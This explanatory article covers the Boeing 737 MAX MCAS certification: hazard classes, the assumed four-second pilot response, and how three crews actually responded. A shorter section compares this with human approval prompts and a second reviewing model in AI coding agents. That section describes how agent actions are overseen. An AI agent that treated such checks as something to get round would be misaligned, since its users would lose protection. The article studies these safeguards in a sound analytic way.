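# Assumed and real human response to failing automation, in the Boeing 737 MAX and in AI agents

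## How safety assessments and AI products count on a person

Before a machine enters service, its manufacturer carries out a safety assessment to show that failures will be rare enough or mild enough to accept. In some assessments, engineers assume that someone will notice a failure and correct it, so they rate the failure as less dangerous. The manufacturer can then call the design safe, which leaves open what happens if the pilot or operator does not step in.

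The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that the US regulator certified in 2017, assumed that pilots would recognize and correct a false nose-down command within about four seconds. Two crashes that began with such commands killed 346 people. Companies that sell AI agents, programs that run commands and edit files on a user's behalf, also rely on a person, who is supposed to look at a risky action and allow or refuse it. Aviation has older and more exact terms for this kind of reliance, and the thoroughly documented MAX case is a good place to learn them.

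### The stabilizer, MCAS and the runaway procedure

An airliner's horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at its tail. On the 737 the whole surface pivots through about 17 degrees, according to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the first crash by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. When the stabilizer's leading edge goes up, the aircraft's nose goes down. Pilots control the nose from moment to moment with the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer that the control column moves. They also adjust the stabilizer itself, which is called trimming, so that the aircraft holds its pitch without a steady push or pull on the column. A single electric motor moves the stabilizer, on command from switches on each control wheel or from automatic systems. Two trim wheels between the pilots turn whenever it moves, and a pilot can also turn them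 by hand to move the stabilizer.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that trimmed the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), the MAX needed it because its engines are larger than the previous model's and mounted higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), these engines make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS restored the heavier feel by moving the stabilizer. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to slow flight near a stall. Because the stabilizer has less effect at low speed, MCAS could move it farther in slow flight, by up to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees a second, that took a little over nine seconds.

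MCAS acted only with the autopilot off, the flaps retracted and the angle of attack above a threshold. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage. But only one of the two flight control computers ran MCAS on any given flight, and each computer read the sensor on its own side, so one false reading was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with their trim switches. If the reading stayed high, however, MCAS issued a new command five seconds after they released the switches, starting from the stabilizer's current position. KNKT traces this behavior to an assumption that crews would trim all the way back to neutral each time.

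A runaway stabilizer is stabilizer movement that nobody commanded. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB, 2019) describes the procedure 737 pilots learn for it. They hold the control column firmly and disengage the autopilot and autothrottle if these are on. They then move two switches to CUTOUT, which cuts power to the trim motor, and trim by hand. Pulling the column back normally interrupts a nose-down trim command. Boeing suppressed this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to trim the nose down as the pilot pulled in order to make the column feel heavier.

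On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In each aircraft the left angle-of-attack sensor gave a false high reading, about 20 degrees above the right one on the Lion Air flight and about 59 degrees above it on the Ethiopian flight. MCAS responded by repeatedly trimming the nose down.

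### The functional hazard assessment

Engineers separate dangerous failures from tolerable ones early, in a step called the functional hazard assessment. They list what each function of the aircraft does and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. They then assign each failure a hazard class based on how bad the result would be. The class determines how unlikely the manufacturer must make the failure. The scheme that the industry used when Boeing certified the MAX had four hazard classes.

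| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew so overloaded or distressed that nobody can rely on it to work accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or a significant increase in crew workload | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
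| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, or a slight increase in crew workload | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |

The four definitions come from a recommended practice of SAE, an engineering society, but the FAA's own advisory circular, from 1988, had only three classes. As KNKT describes it, the circular put major at 1 in 10 million and minor at 1 in 100,000, so the same class name could stand for probabilities a hundred times apart. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel that examined the certification, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had used a combination of circulars and followed none of them in its entirety. Boeing rated a false MCAS command in normal flight "major". The NTSB explains that rating as a "remote" probability and lists "hazardous" and "catastrophic" as separate classes, so the rating is best read on the four-class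 scale.

Assessors class a failure as hazardous rather than major partly by judging whether the crew could still do its work. They make this judgment about pilots before anyone calculates how reliable a part is.

A false MCAS command shows how much can depend on that opinion, because the pilots' response alone can determine how serious the same sensor fault becomes. If they recognize the command at once, trim back fully and cut off the trim motor, they face some hard work and a few uncomfortable seconds. If they trim back only part of the way, each new command adds to what remains of the last, and the FAA found that several commands together produced more nose-down trim than the crews could counter with the elevators alone. JATR judged that mistrim after a stabilizer runaway could be hazardous or even catastrophic.

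Boeing rated the failure on the assumption of a good response. It told the NTSB in 2019 that the "major" class rested on three conclusions:

- Pilots would readily recognize the movement from the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier column.
- They could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim.
- If the nose-down trim continued, they would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it.

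FAA guidance allowed a manufacturer to assume that pilots would respond appropriately if it designed its controls and warnings to minimize crew error. Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models. These assumptions were not absurd, since on the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft and eventually stopped it with the cutout switches.

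The severity rating determined how reliable the sensor system had to be. Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If the resulting failure is rated major, a design with one sensor just meets the requirement. If it is rated hazardous, the same design fails 100 times too often, and if catastrophic, 10,000 times too often. The usual remedy is redundancy. With two sensors that fail independently, and software that acts only when they agree, both must be wrong in the same hour, which happens about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). That would satisfy any of the four classes, but real sensors can share a cause of failure, such as a maintenance error, which makes simultaneous failures more likely than this calculation suggests. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to read both sensors, and the software now disables it for the rest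 of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time.

The class also determines how thoroughly the manufacturer must study a failure. The aviation site AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyze the failure more rigorously. According to the aviation site AirlineRatings, the investigators also noted that because of the lower class, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees of movement or repeated false activations in a simulator. Boeing's account of the full movement is hard to reconcile with this. It told the NTSB that pilots had assessed an uncommanded movement to the maximum that MCAS could command, and that a new simulator evaluation, after Boeing revised MCAS for low speeds in 2016, had left the class unchanged.

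### Credited human action

A credited human action is a person's response that a safety argument counts as protection, so that other protection can be weaker. For example, a hotel might leave its pool unfenced because a lifeguard is on duty. The lifeguard's watching is credited because it stands in for the fence. If the pool were fenced, the same watching would be extra protection, and a moment's inattention would matter far less. In the MAX, the pilots' response stood in for a second sensor.

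"Credit" is an ordinary term in safety analysis and need not refer to people. JATR found that Boeing's assessment took credit for the chance, put at 1 in 1,000, that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and maneuvers. Boeing applied this credit to an MCAS failure of the hazardous class, for which the limit is 10⁻⁷. Since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, the system itself could fail a thousand times more often with the credit than the limit alone would allow. JATR objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant to help choose flight tests, not to support this sort of calculation.

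That credit was written down as a number, which a reviewer could dispute. The credit for pilots was implicit in the choice of class, so nobody had to write down the probability that a crew would respond late or do something else. The NTSB notes that a joint study by the FAA and industry found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The assessment therefore in effect treated the expected response as certain.

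### AI agents and approval prompts

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only replies with text. Coding agents are common. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent works through it on the developer's computer, often in dozens of steps.

Some of those steps can do damage, and one safeguard is an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent carries it out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called Manual mode that makes it stop and ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Suppose a developer asks for a new tool and the agent proposes to install it with a command of the form `curl | bash`. This command would download a file from the internet and immediately run every line of it, usually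 with the same permissions on the computer that the developer has. Claude Code shows the command and waits for the developer's decision. The command shows only where the file comes from, so a developer who wants to know what it will do has to open the file separately and read it.

Whether that approval is a credited human action depends on what else protects the computer. Anthropic's documentation separates the permission mode, which determines whether the agent asks before acting, from isolation, which limits what an action can reach once it runs. A developer who works inside an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it still has some protection after approving a harmful command. One who skips isolation because they plan to check each command is relying on those checks.

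Most Claude Code sessions no longer begin in manual mode. In recent versions, an interactive session starts by default in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions instead of a person. By default, that model blocks commands that download and execute code. Anthropic cautions that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review on sensitive operations, so it still relies on a person for those. The default is stricter for scripted runs, where there may be nobody at the keyboard, and the program refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged in advance for something to approve it.

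Companies and regulators often describe such arrangements as having a "human in the loop". The phrase has no single technical definition, but people generally take it to mean that a person decides what an automated system does, or can at least stop it. These are different jobs. In Manual mode, the agent does not take the action until the developer answers. MCAS moved the stabilizer first, and the pilots had to notice, work out the cause and intervene while the aircraft was already pitching down. In either arrangement, the phrase establishes only that somebody has the power to refuse an action or stop the machine. How often people with that power actually refuse a dangerous action, or stop one in time, has to be measured.

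## The four-second response that the MCAS assessment assumed

The four-second figure began as an instruction to test pilots. Before the FAA approves an airliner, test pilots deliberately trigger malfunctions and recover from them to show that the aircraft stays controllable. The FAA describes acceptable ways to do this in documents called advisory circulars. In two of them, a flight test guide and *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), it asks test pilots to wait before they recover.

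### One second to recognize, three to react

The wait consists of recognition time, which runs from the start of a failure until the pilot realizes what is wrong, and reaction time, which runs from then until the pilot begins to correct it. According to JATR, test programs often allow one second for recognition and three for reaction, so a test pilot who has triggered a fault lets it develop for about four seconds. The FAA wrote in its 2014 circular that "Recovery action should not be initiated until 3 seconds after the recognition point".

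A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, and could correct it almost at once. The pilot waits so that the aircraft strays about as far from its flight path as it might with a less prepared pilot at the controls.

JATR found that manufacturers seem to have turned this test condition into a prediction, designing aircraft on the assumption that a pilot will respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. The minimum delay for test pilots thus became the maximum expected of line pilots, who fly ordinary passenger services. Manufacturers also predict that the pilot will know the right response, which the test takes for granted.

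The FAA's guidance did little to discourage this. It acknowledges that pilots may take longer to recognize some failures than others, but it requires a manufacturer to justify its assumed recognition time only if that time is under one second, however hard the failure is to spot. JATR doubted that manufacturers were following the spirit of that guidance.

The panel also looked for studies that supported the figures and found none. It traced the three seconds back to an FAA circular on autopilots from July 1968, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. The FAA replaced that circular with *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), which it revised in 2014, but it kept the three-second figure. JATR judged that the figure may no longer be appropriate, because autopilots have become more reliable, alerts have improved, and pilots may not watch the automation as closely as they once did.

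MCAS fits this history awkwardly because the 2014 circular is mainly about autopilots and automatic thrust, and MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off. That could count in Boeing's favor, since a pilot flying by hand feels the column grow heavy, while one watching an autopilot has to notice a change on the instruments. But a heavy column can have several causes. The pilot has to recognize that the stabilizer is moving on its own, which may happen well after the pilot senses that something is wrong.

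JATR recommended that the FAA base both times on scientific studies that account for the working environment, the circumstances of the failure and the effect of surprise. It also wanted manufacturers to validate a response time for each failure, considering everything else the failure sets off in the cockpit. Test pilots would then wait that long before responding. The panel based its recommendations partly on research in which airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

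### How far the stabilizer moves in four seconds

At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would move 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees in four seconds. JATR reports the reasoning that a pilot should have no problem overcoming a movement of a little over one degree. A full command lasted 9.3 seconds, so a pilot who responded as assumed would stop a false command before it was half finished.

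The four-second assumption mattered less in the original design of MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing changed MCAS in March 2016, a year before certification. Until then, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. If the original version moved it at the same rate as the later one, a false command would have ended by itself after 2.2 seconds, before the pilot was assumed to respond.

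| Time until the pilot stops the movement | Movement with the original 0.6-degree limit | Movement with the 2.5-degree limit of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54 degrees | 0.54 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.08 degrees |
| 6 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.62 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The angles in the table don't directly measure danger, because the larger limit applied at low speed, where each degree has less effect. But the software's earlier limit kept a single false movement small whatever the pilot did, while after the change the size of that movement depended on how quickly the pilot stopped it.

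It also depended on what the pilot did first. The FAA's three seconds mark the moment when recovery begins. The House Committee describes the guidance more strongly, as a presumption that pilots will complete the runaway stabilizer procedure within four seconds, but the wording of the 2014 circular does not go that far. With MCAS the difference matters. Pulling the column back, the natural reaction to a dropping nose, did not interrupt MCAS, so the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot used the trim or cutout switches or the command ran out. (On both accident flights, the first command ran for nine or ten seconds.)

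A late response also makes the remedy harder. A crew that cuts off the trim motor before trimming back has to turn the trim wheel by hand. JATR found that this takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabilizer is out of position, which depends on how long the pilots took to respond. It recommended that the FAA review Boeing's four-second assumption to make sure it was conservative.

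JATR's figure for the four-second argument is 0.27 degrees per second, the rate at which MCAS moved the stabilizer. When JATR published its findings, Bloomberg wrongly reported that Boeing and the FAA had considered only how pilots would react to a stabilizer moving at 0.2 degrees per second, which would have made the four-second estimate 0.8 degrees instead of 1.08. JATR ties the slower rate to a different demonstration. Under a rule on out-of-trim flight, manufacturers show how the aircraft handles after three seconds of unwanted trim. Boeing used 0.2 degrees per second, the rate of the main electric trim with the flaps up, and so tested 0.6 degrees instead of the 0.81 it would have tested at the MCAS rate. JATR pointed out that a failure could move the stabilizer at the faster rate, and it recommended that the FAA take such rates into account.

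### Four assumptions about pilots

Boeing told the NTSB that, when it assessed MCAS hazards in the simulator, it made assumptions based on FAA guidance. Four of them were about how a failure would look to pilots and what they would do:

- Pilots will readily recognize a movement that they did not command, and they can override it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
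- Countering the failure will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Crews will follow the procedures they have memorized for the failure.

None of the items on this list contains a number. The closest is "immediately", which the MCAS assessment took to mean four seconds. The NTSB found the list consistent with two regulations and the FAA's flight test guide, but the wording serves a different purpose there. One of the regulations requires manufacturers to design systems like MCAS so that a pilot can at first counteract a failure without exceptional skill or strength. In a hazard assessment, the same words can become an assumption about what pilots will do.

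The line about relieving control forces comes almost word for word from the flight test guide. The FAA used it there to define which control forces count as short-term, reasoning that pilots retrim immediately and so heavy forces never last long. Boeing applied the sentence to a failure in which the forces came back each time MCAS issued a new command. At a House hearing in October 2019, John Hamilton, Boeing's chief engineer for commercial airplanes, said that MCAS had put the aircraft into a dive when it was not trimmed out by the crews "as we assumed it would be".

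### What pilots met in the simulator

Boeing put pilots in a simulator to check the hazard class. Its engineers made the stabilizer move at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying how pilots respond to an uncommanded movement whatever the cause, so it did not simulate any of the failures that could trigger MCAS.

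It is reasonable to use one test for several faults that produce the same movement, but only if the faults do nothing else that pilots would notice. A false angle-of-attack reading can also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and it brings up alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. None of these effects appeared in the tests or in the safety assessment of the stabilizer trim that the NTSB reviewed. Boeing had therefore tested how pilots respond to a false MCAS command only when nothing else seemed to be wrong.

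JATR's members flew Boeing's engineering simulator and found that it did not reproduce the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand, so it may have hidden that difficulty too. The panel also found that nobody had singled out MCAS for extra scrutiny from a human factors perspective (the study of how people work with equipment), so Boeing designed no human factors tests for it.

The House Committee's report reproduces emails that Boeing staff exchanged in June 2016, after a test pilot had noticed MCAS working against the pilot's own trim inputs in a low-speed maneuver. One engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on the accident flights. Another engineer did not see a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which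 is close to what later happened.

At a meeting on June 22, 2016, participants agreed that a false high reading would also set off other systems, such as the stick shaker, and that MCAS was "small in comparison", so they saw no need for a redesign. They evidently knew that the stick shaker would accompany a false MCAS command, and they took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS. The NTSB was later concerned that several alarms at once can make it harder for pilots to work out which procedure comes first. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated false commands and judged them no worse than a single one.

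### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing had evidence of slow responses early in the program. According to the House Committee, a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots on November 1, 2012, about recent simulator sessions in which they had faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn, a steadily tightening turn that test pilots fly. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognized the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches, had less help with trimming the nose back up, and found the condition "catastrophic".

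The engineer asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of the system would respond quickly enough for Boeing to rate the failure as hazardous, or whether Boeing should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough" and rate it as catastrophic. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the pilot who had reacted faster replied that the question needed more analysis.

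Boeing recorded the result in its coordination sheets, the internal documents that set out the requirements for MCAS. Six versions from 2015 to 2018 contain it in almost the same words, and the last is dated more than a year after certification. The engineers gave about four seconds as the typical reaction time and rated the failure hazardous, assuming that the pilots worked together and were trained to recognize the runaway. If the reaction took more than ten seconds, they rated it catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding.

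Boeing's own tests therefore gave the four-second assumption some support, though perhaps very little. If the sheets rely on the sessions in the 2012 email, "typical" describes one of two pilots. Two pilots are too few to show how long pilots usually take or how often a crew would be slow. But one professional test pilot took more than twice the assumed time in a simulator, with a runaway stabilizer as the only fault.

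The hazard classes depend on the effect of a failure and set no time limit for the pilots' response. Some accounts make ten seconds sound like a legal threshold. Aviation Week, for example, writes that certain failures count as catastrophic if pilots need at least ten seconds to counter them. According to the sheets, increasing the response time in this maneuver from four seconds to more than ten made the effect of the same fault severe enough to move it from hazardous to catastrophic, which makes the acceptable probability a hundred times smaller.

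Boeing's "major" rating applied to the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and maneuvers in routine service. The 2012 session tested a wind-up turn, which belongs to a wider range, and according to the sheets, the engineers had not assessed recovery from a dive in the normal range. The result therefore does not prove that the rating was wrong, but it was a warning that the rating could depend on how quickly the pilot responded. Boeing should have checked whether the same was true in ordinary flight.

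At least four of the Boeing employees authorized to do certification work for the FAA wrote, reviewed, approved or received copies of the sheets that recorded the ten-second response. The House Committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about it, and Boeing could find no record of sharing the sheets with the agency. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told committee staff that he learned of the response only while preparing for his 2020 interview with them. He had approved MCAS without knowing about it, or that the system relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, had not heard of the ten-second response either.

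According to the committee, quoted in Aviation Week, nobody told the FAA because "there was no specific requirement to do so". The way Boeing and the FAA exchanged information also made the omission easy. JATR found that the FAA received only a summary of the functional hazard assessment, while the detailed analysis and its important assumptions stayed in the coordination sheets. Even the summary arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design of MCAS.

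Teal and the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, played down the result when the committee asked about it. Teal said that a runaway stabilizer would obviously be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene, and Dickson said that pilots train for a well-known procedure. The committee replied that this missed the point, because the pilot in the simulator had tried to intervene but was too slow.

### The class "major" and the single sensor

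Because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time, it classified the hazard as "major", which the House Committee notes was not severe enough to require a second angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS. In December 2015, one of Boeing's authorized engineers asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS that relied less on pilots. The system on its KC-46 tanker for the US Air Force uses at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation, and has limited power to push the nose down. A pilot can deactivate it by pulling back on the column. This design limits the harm if a pilot is slow to diagnose a false command.

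Four weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union of American Airlines pilots. They denied that a single failure could defeat MCAS. One said that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system", which in effect made the pilot the backup. Boeing's engineers had rated the runaway as no worse than hazardous partly on the condition that pilots were trained. But in March 2016, within hours of approving the more powerful MCAS, Boeing had asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. MAX pilots had learned the general procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but most did not know that MCAS existed.

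Boeing says in its defense that it followed accepted guidance, and the NTSB's view of the four assumptions supports this. Aviation Week also describes the four-second figure as consistent with accepted FAA standards, and JATR's chair wrote that the standards for pilot response had served the industry well for decades. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, Boeing acknowledged that it had not analyzed false angle-of-attack data in one of its failure assessments and had not repeated that assessment after redesigning MCAS, but it concluded that neither omission broke the rules. In a draft report from early 2019, the FAA's reviewers also found no violations, although the committee said the draft implied that the reaction-time assumptions were faulty.

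This defense is strong for the four-second figure, which Boeing did not invent and other manufacturers seem to have used in the same way, but it is weaker for the tests. Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer could assume a good response partly because the warnings were well designed, and Boeing had not examined the warnings that would come with a false MCAS command. A manufacturer can reasonably rely on a general figure when it knows nothing better, but Boeing had a result specific to MCAS from the 2012 session, which the FAA lacked, and that gave it a reason to check whether the figure held for this failure.

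In December 2018, five weeks after the first crash, FAA analysts assumed that one pilot in 100 would not react properly to a false MCAS command. Even on that assumption, and with a new directive reminding crews of the runaway procedure, they calculated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause more than 15 fatal crashes over an assumed 30-year lifetime for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or about one every two years. The House Committee thought that 99 correct responses in 100 was far too optimistic.

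The analysts' figure shows how much Boeing was asking of pilots. The sensor in the earlier example gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If one crew in 100 fails to respond properly and crashes, there will be one crash in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet that limit with a single sensor, crews would have to respond correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000.

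## What the crews faced and how they responded

Three airline crews faced false MCAS commands on passenger flights. The first landed safely in Jakarta on the night of October 28, 2018. Lion Air 610 crashed the next morning in the same aircraft, and Ethiopian 302 crashed in March 2019. Flight data recorders logged what MCAS and the pilots did on each flight, so the pilots' responses can be compared with the four-second response that Boeing assumed.

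### One false reading, several alarms

On all three flights, the captain's stick shaker started at about liftoff and continued for most or all of the flight. The aircraft uses the angle of attack to correct its speed and altitude readings, so the left and right displays soon disagreed, and the alerts IAS DISAGREE (for indicated airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE (for altitude) appeared. Both Lion Air crews also saw a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the control column feels. According to the NTSB, the Ethiopian crew got a Master Caution, a general light that prompts pilots to look for another warning.

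None of these alarms identified the faulty sensor. Boeing had designed an alert for that, AOA DISAGREE, but a software error restricted it to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air had not chosen. The alarms began before MCAS activated, because MCAS could act only with the flaps retracted. The crew of Lion Air 610 had been dealing with them for almost two minutes when MCAS first moved the stabilizer.

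### The flight that landed

Before the flight on October 28, an engineer told the captain that the left angle-of-attack sensor had just been replaced. When the alarms began, the captain compared the displays, decided his own was wrong and handed control to the first officer, whose display was working.

A third pilot, an off-duty first officer also qualified on the MAX, was riding in the cockpit's spare seat. As the captain looked down to get a checklist, the off-duty pilot warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was heavy, and the captain told him to trim. But a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer moved nose-down again by itself. After three rounds of this, he said the column was too heavy to hold.

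The captain concluded that the stabilizer was running away and moved the switches to CUTOUT 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the first false command. MCAS had issued 12 false commands by then. A few minutes later he switched the stabilizer motor back on, and the nose-down trim returned almost at once. He cut the motor off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta, with the stick shaker rattling the whole way. The captain later told investigators of a sense of panic and mental pressure, and said the noise had made it hard to communicate.

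### Lion Air 610

The next morning's captain had the flu, and the airline had called the first officer at 4 a.m. about a schedule change. The captain was flying when the flaps retracted and MCAS moved the stabilizer for about 10 seconds. He pulled back on the column within two seconds but did not use the trim switches until about 11 seconds after the movement began.

He also asked for the flaps to be extended slightly again. This disabled MCAS, which the pilots could not have known because nobody had told them the system existed. About two minutes later the flaps were fully retracted again, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of the change. MCAS then issued more than 20 commands in six minutes.

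For over five of those minutes the captain held the aircraft near 5,000 feet by countering each command with nose-up trim. Meanwhile, the first officer took more than a minute to find the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, then read it aloud. The checklist could not have solved the problem, because it told the crew to compare airspeeds once the aircraft was trimmed and stable, and MCAS kept putting it out of trim. The two airspeeds also differed by only about 15 knots, and the checklist treated a speed as unreliable if it was off by more than 20. The crew had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency, so the controller kept giving them new headings, eight in all.

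Then the captain asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much he had been trimming. Over the next minute, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force. Certification rules allow 75 pounds, for a short time and with both hands. The recording ended one minute after he said "I have control".

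### Ethiopian 302

The first false MCAS command on the Ethiopian flight lasted nine seconds. The captain began to trim about three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after the stabilizer started to move, and reversed only part of the movement. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS issued another command. He reversed all of that one, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

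The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and used them to turn off the trim motor, but they still had to pull hard to stay level. Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) records that they tried to trim by hand and found that it was not working. The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim about 32 seconds before the crash, so somebody had evidently switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the nose dropped.

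| | Lion Air, October 28 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of first false command | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| First nose-up trim | After the command ended | About 11 seconds after it began | About 12 seconds after it began |
| Use of cutout switches | 3 minutes 40 seconds after the first command | Never | After the second command, later reversed |
| False commands | 12 before the cutout | More than 20 | 4, one of them with the trim motor off |

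### Pulling, trimming and diagnosing

Whether these crews responded in time depends on what counts as a response. The two Lion Air crews pulled back on the column within about three seconds, faster than Boeing assumed. But they were reacting to a dropping nose and an increasingly heavy column, as pilots would whatever the cause. Pulling held the nose up for the moment, but with MCAS active it didn't stop the stabilizer.

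Trimming moves the stabilizer back, but all three crews were slow to do it. None trimmed until the first command had run its full length, by which time the stabilizer had moved more than twice as far as it would have in four seconds. Indonesia's investigators found the delay understandable because the pilots had already countered the movement with the column and so had less reason to use the trim switches.

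A pilot can trim many times without diagnosing why it keeps being necessary. The captain of Lion Air 610 did this, and it worked while he was flying, but the first officer did not trim as consistently when he took over. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches after two MCAS commands, where the October 28 crew had needed 12, but they cut the power while the stabilizer was still well out of position, which left them only the hand-turned wheel to move it. Only the October 28 crew both kept up with the trimming and cut off the motor for good.

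Boeing's assessment had treated these steps as alternatives, with the cutout switches available but not required. This may well have been right for a single false command. Indonesia's investigators rejected it for repeated commands, which a pilot could not counter with the column unless the crew also trimmed far enough each time.

### Why it did not look like a runaway stabilizer

In a textbook runaway, the stabilizer keeps moving, but a false MCAS command stopped by itself after at most 10 seconds, or sooner if the pilot trimmed. MCAS then paused for five seconds. To a pilot who pressed the trim switch and felt the column lighten, the trim system would have seemed to be working.

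A trim wheel turning on its own was not unusual either, because the 737 has long had a Speed Trim System, which moves the stabilizer automatically in ordinary manual flight. A crew that had never heard of MCAS could easily mistake it for that system. MCAS moved the wheel faster, but a pilot would have had to notice the difference over a stick shaker loud enough to hide the sound of the wheel. The best evidence of this confusion comes from the captain who stopped the fault without knowing what it was. In his report after landing on October 28, he wrote that the Speed Trim System had been "running to the wrong direction" and that he suspected the difference in airspeeds was the cause.

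The first alarms had also given every crew good reason to think the problem was unreliable airspeed, which has a different procedure. Pilots memorize the opening steps of that procedure, as they do for a runaway stabilizer. Both Lion Air captains called for the unreliable airspeed checklist before anything was wrong with the trim.

The NTSB's main finding, in September 2019, was that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from one another and did not match what Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" how several alarms at once might change what pilots do. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing to redo the relevant assessments with every alert that might accompany a failure, and require the same of other manufacturers wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly.

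The evidence for this finding about the assessment is strong, because Boeing had left the alarms out of its tests. It is harder to say how much the alarms contributed to the crashes. The crews also had no description of MCAS, and they faced a fault that kept coming back. Three flights are too few to separate these influences, particularly as every crew that faced a false MCAS command also faced the alarms.

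### The case against the crews

Many people in aviation have put more of the blame on the pilots, and they have evidence. A month after the first crash, Fortune (2018) pointed out that the Lion Air 610 pilots had kept the aircraft under control for about 10 minutes and that an earlier crew had landed it with identical failures. Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and NTSB investigator, asked "why one crew was able to cope" and the next was not.

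In December 2018, a team from Boeing, Lion Air, the FAA, the NTSB and the Indonesian authorities flew the scenario in Boeing's engineering simulator. The pilots could control the aircraft as long as they kept countering MCAS with the trim switches, and the runaway stabilizer procedure solved the problem. When they trimmed in short bursts, as the first officer of Lion Air 610 had, they could not hold altitude. Because these pilots knew what was coming, the exercise shows that recovery was possible but gives little evidence of how likely it was. Even so, they found the repeated MCAS commands demanding, the radio calls distracting and the airspeed checklist hard to get through.

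The Lion Air first officer's training records already showed difficulty handling the aircraft and picking the right checklist. The airline had responded with extra briefings and practice, which evidently did not help enough. The captain's records included a remark that his teamwork needed to improve, and on the flight he did not divide up the work clearly or describe the state of the aircraft when he handed over control.

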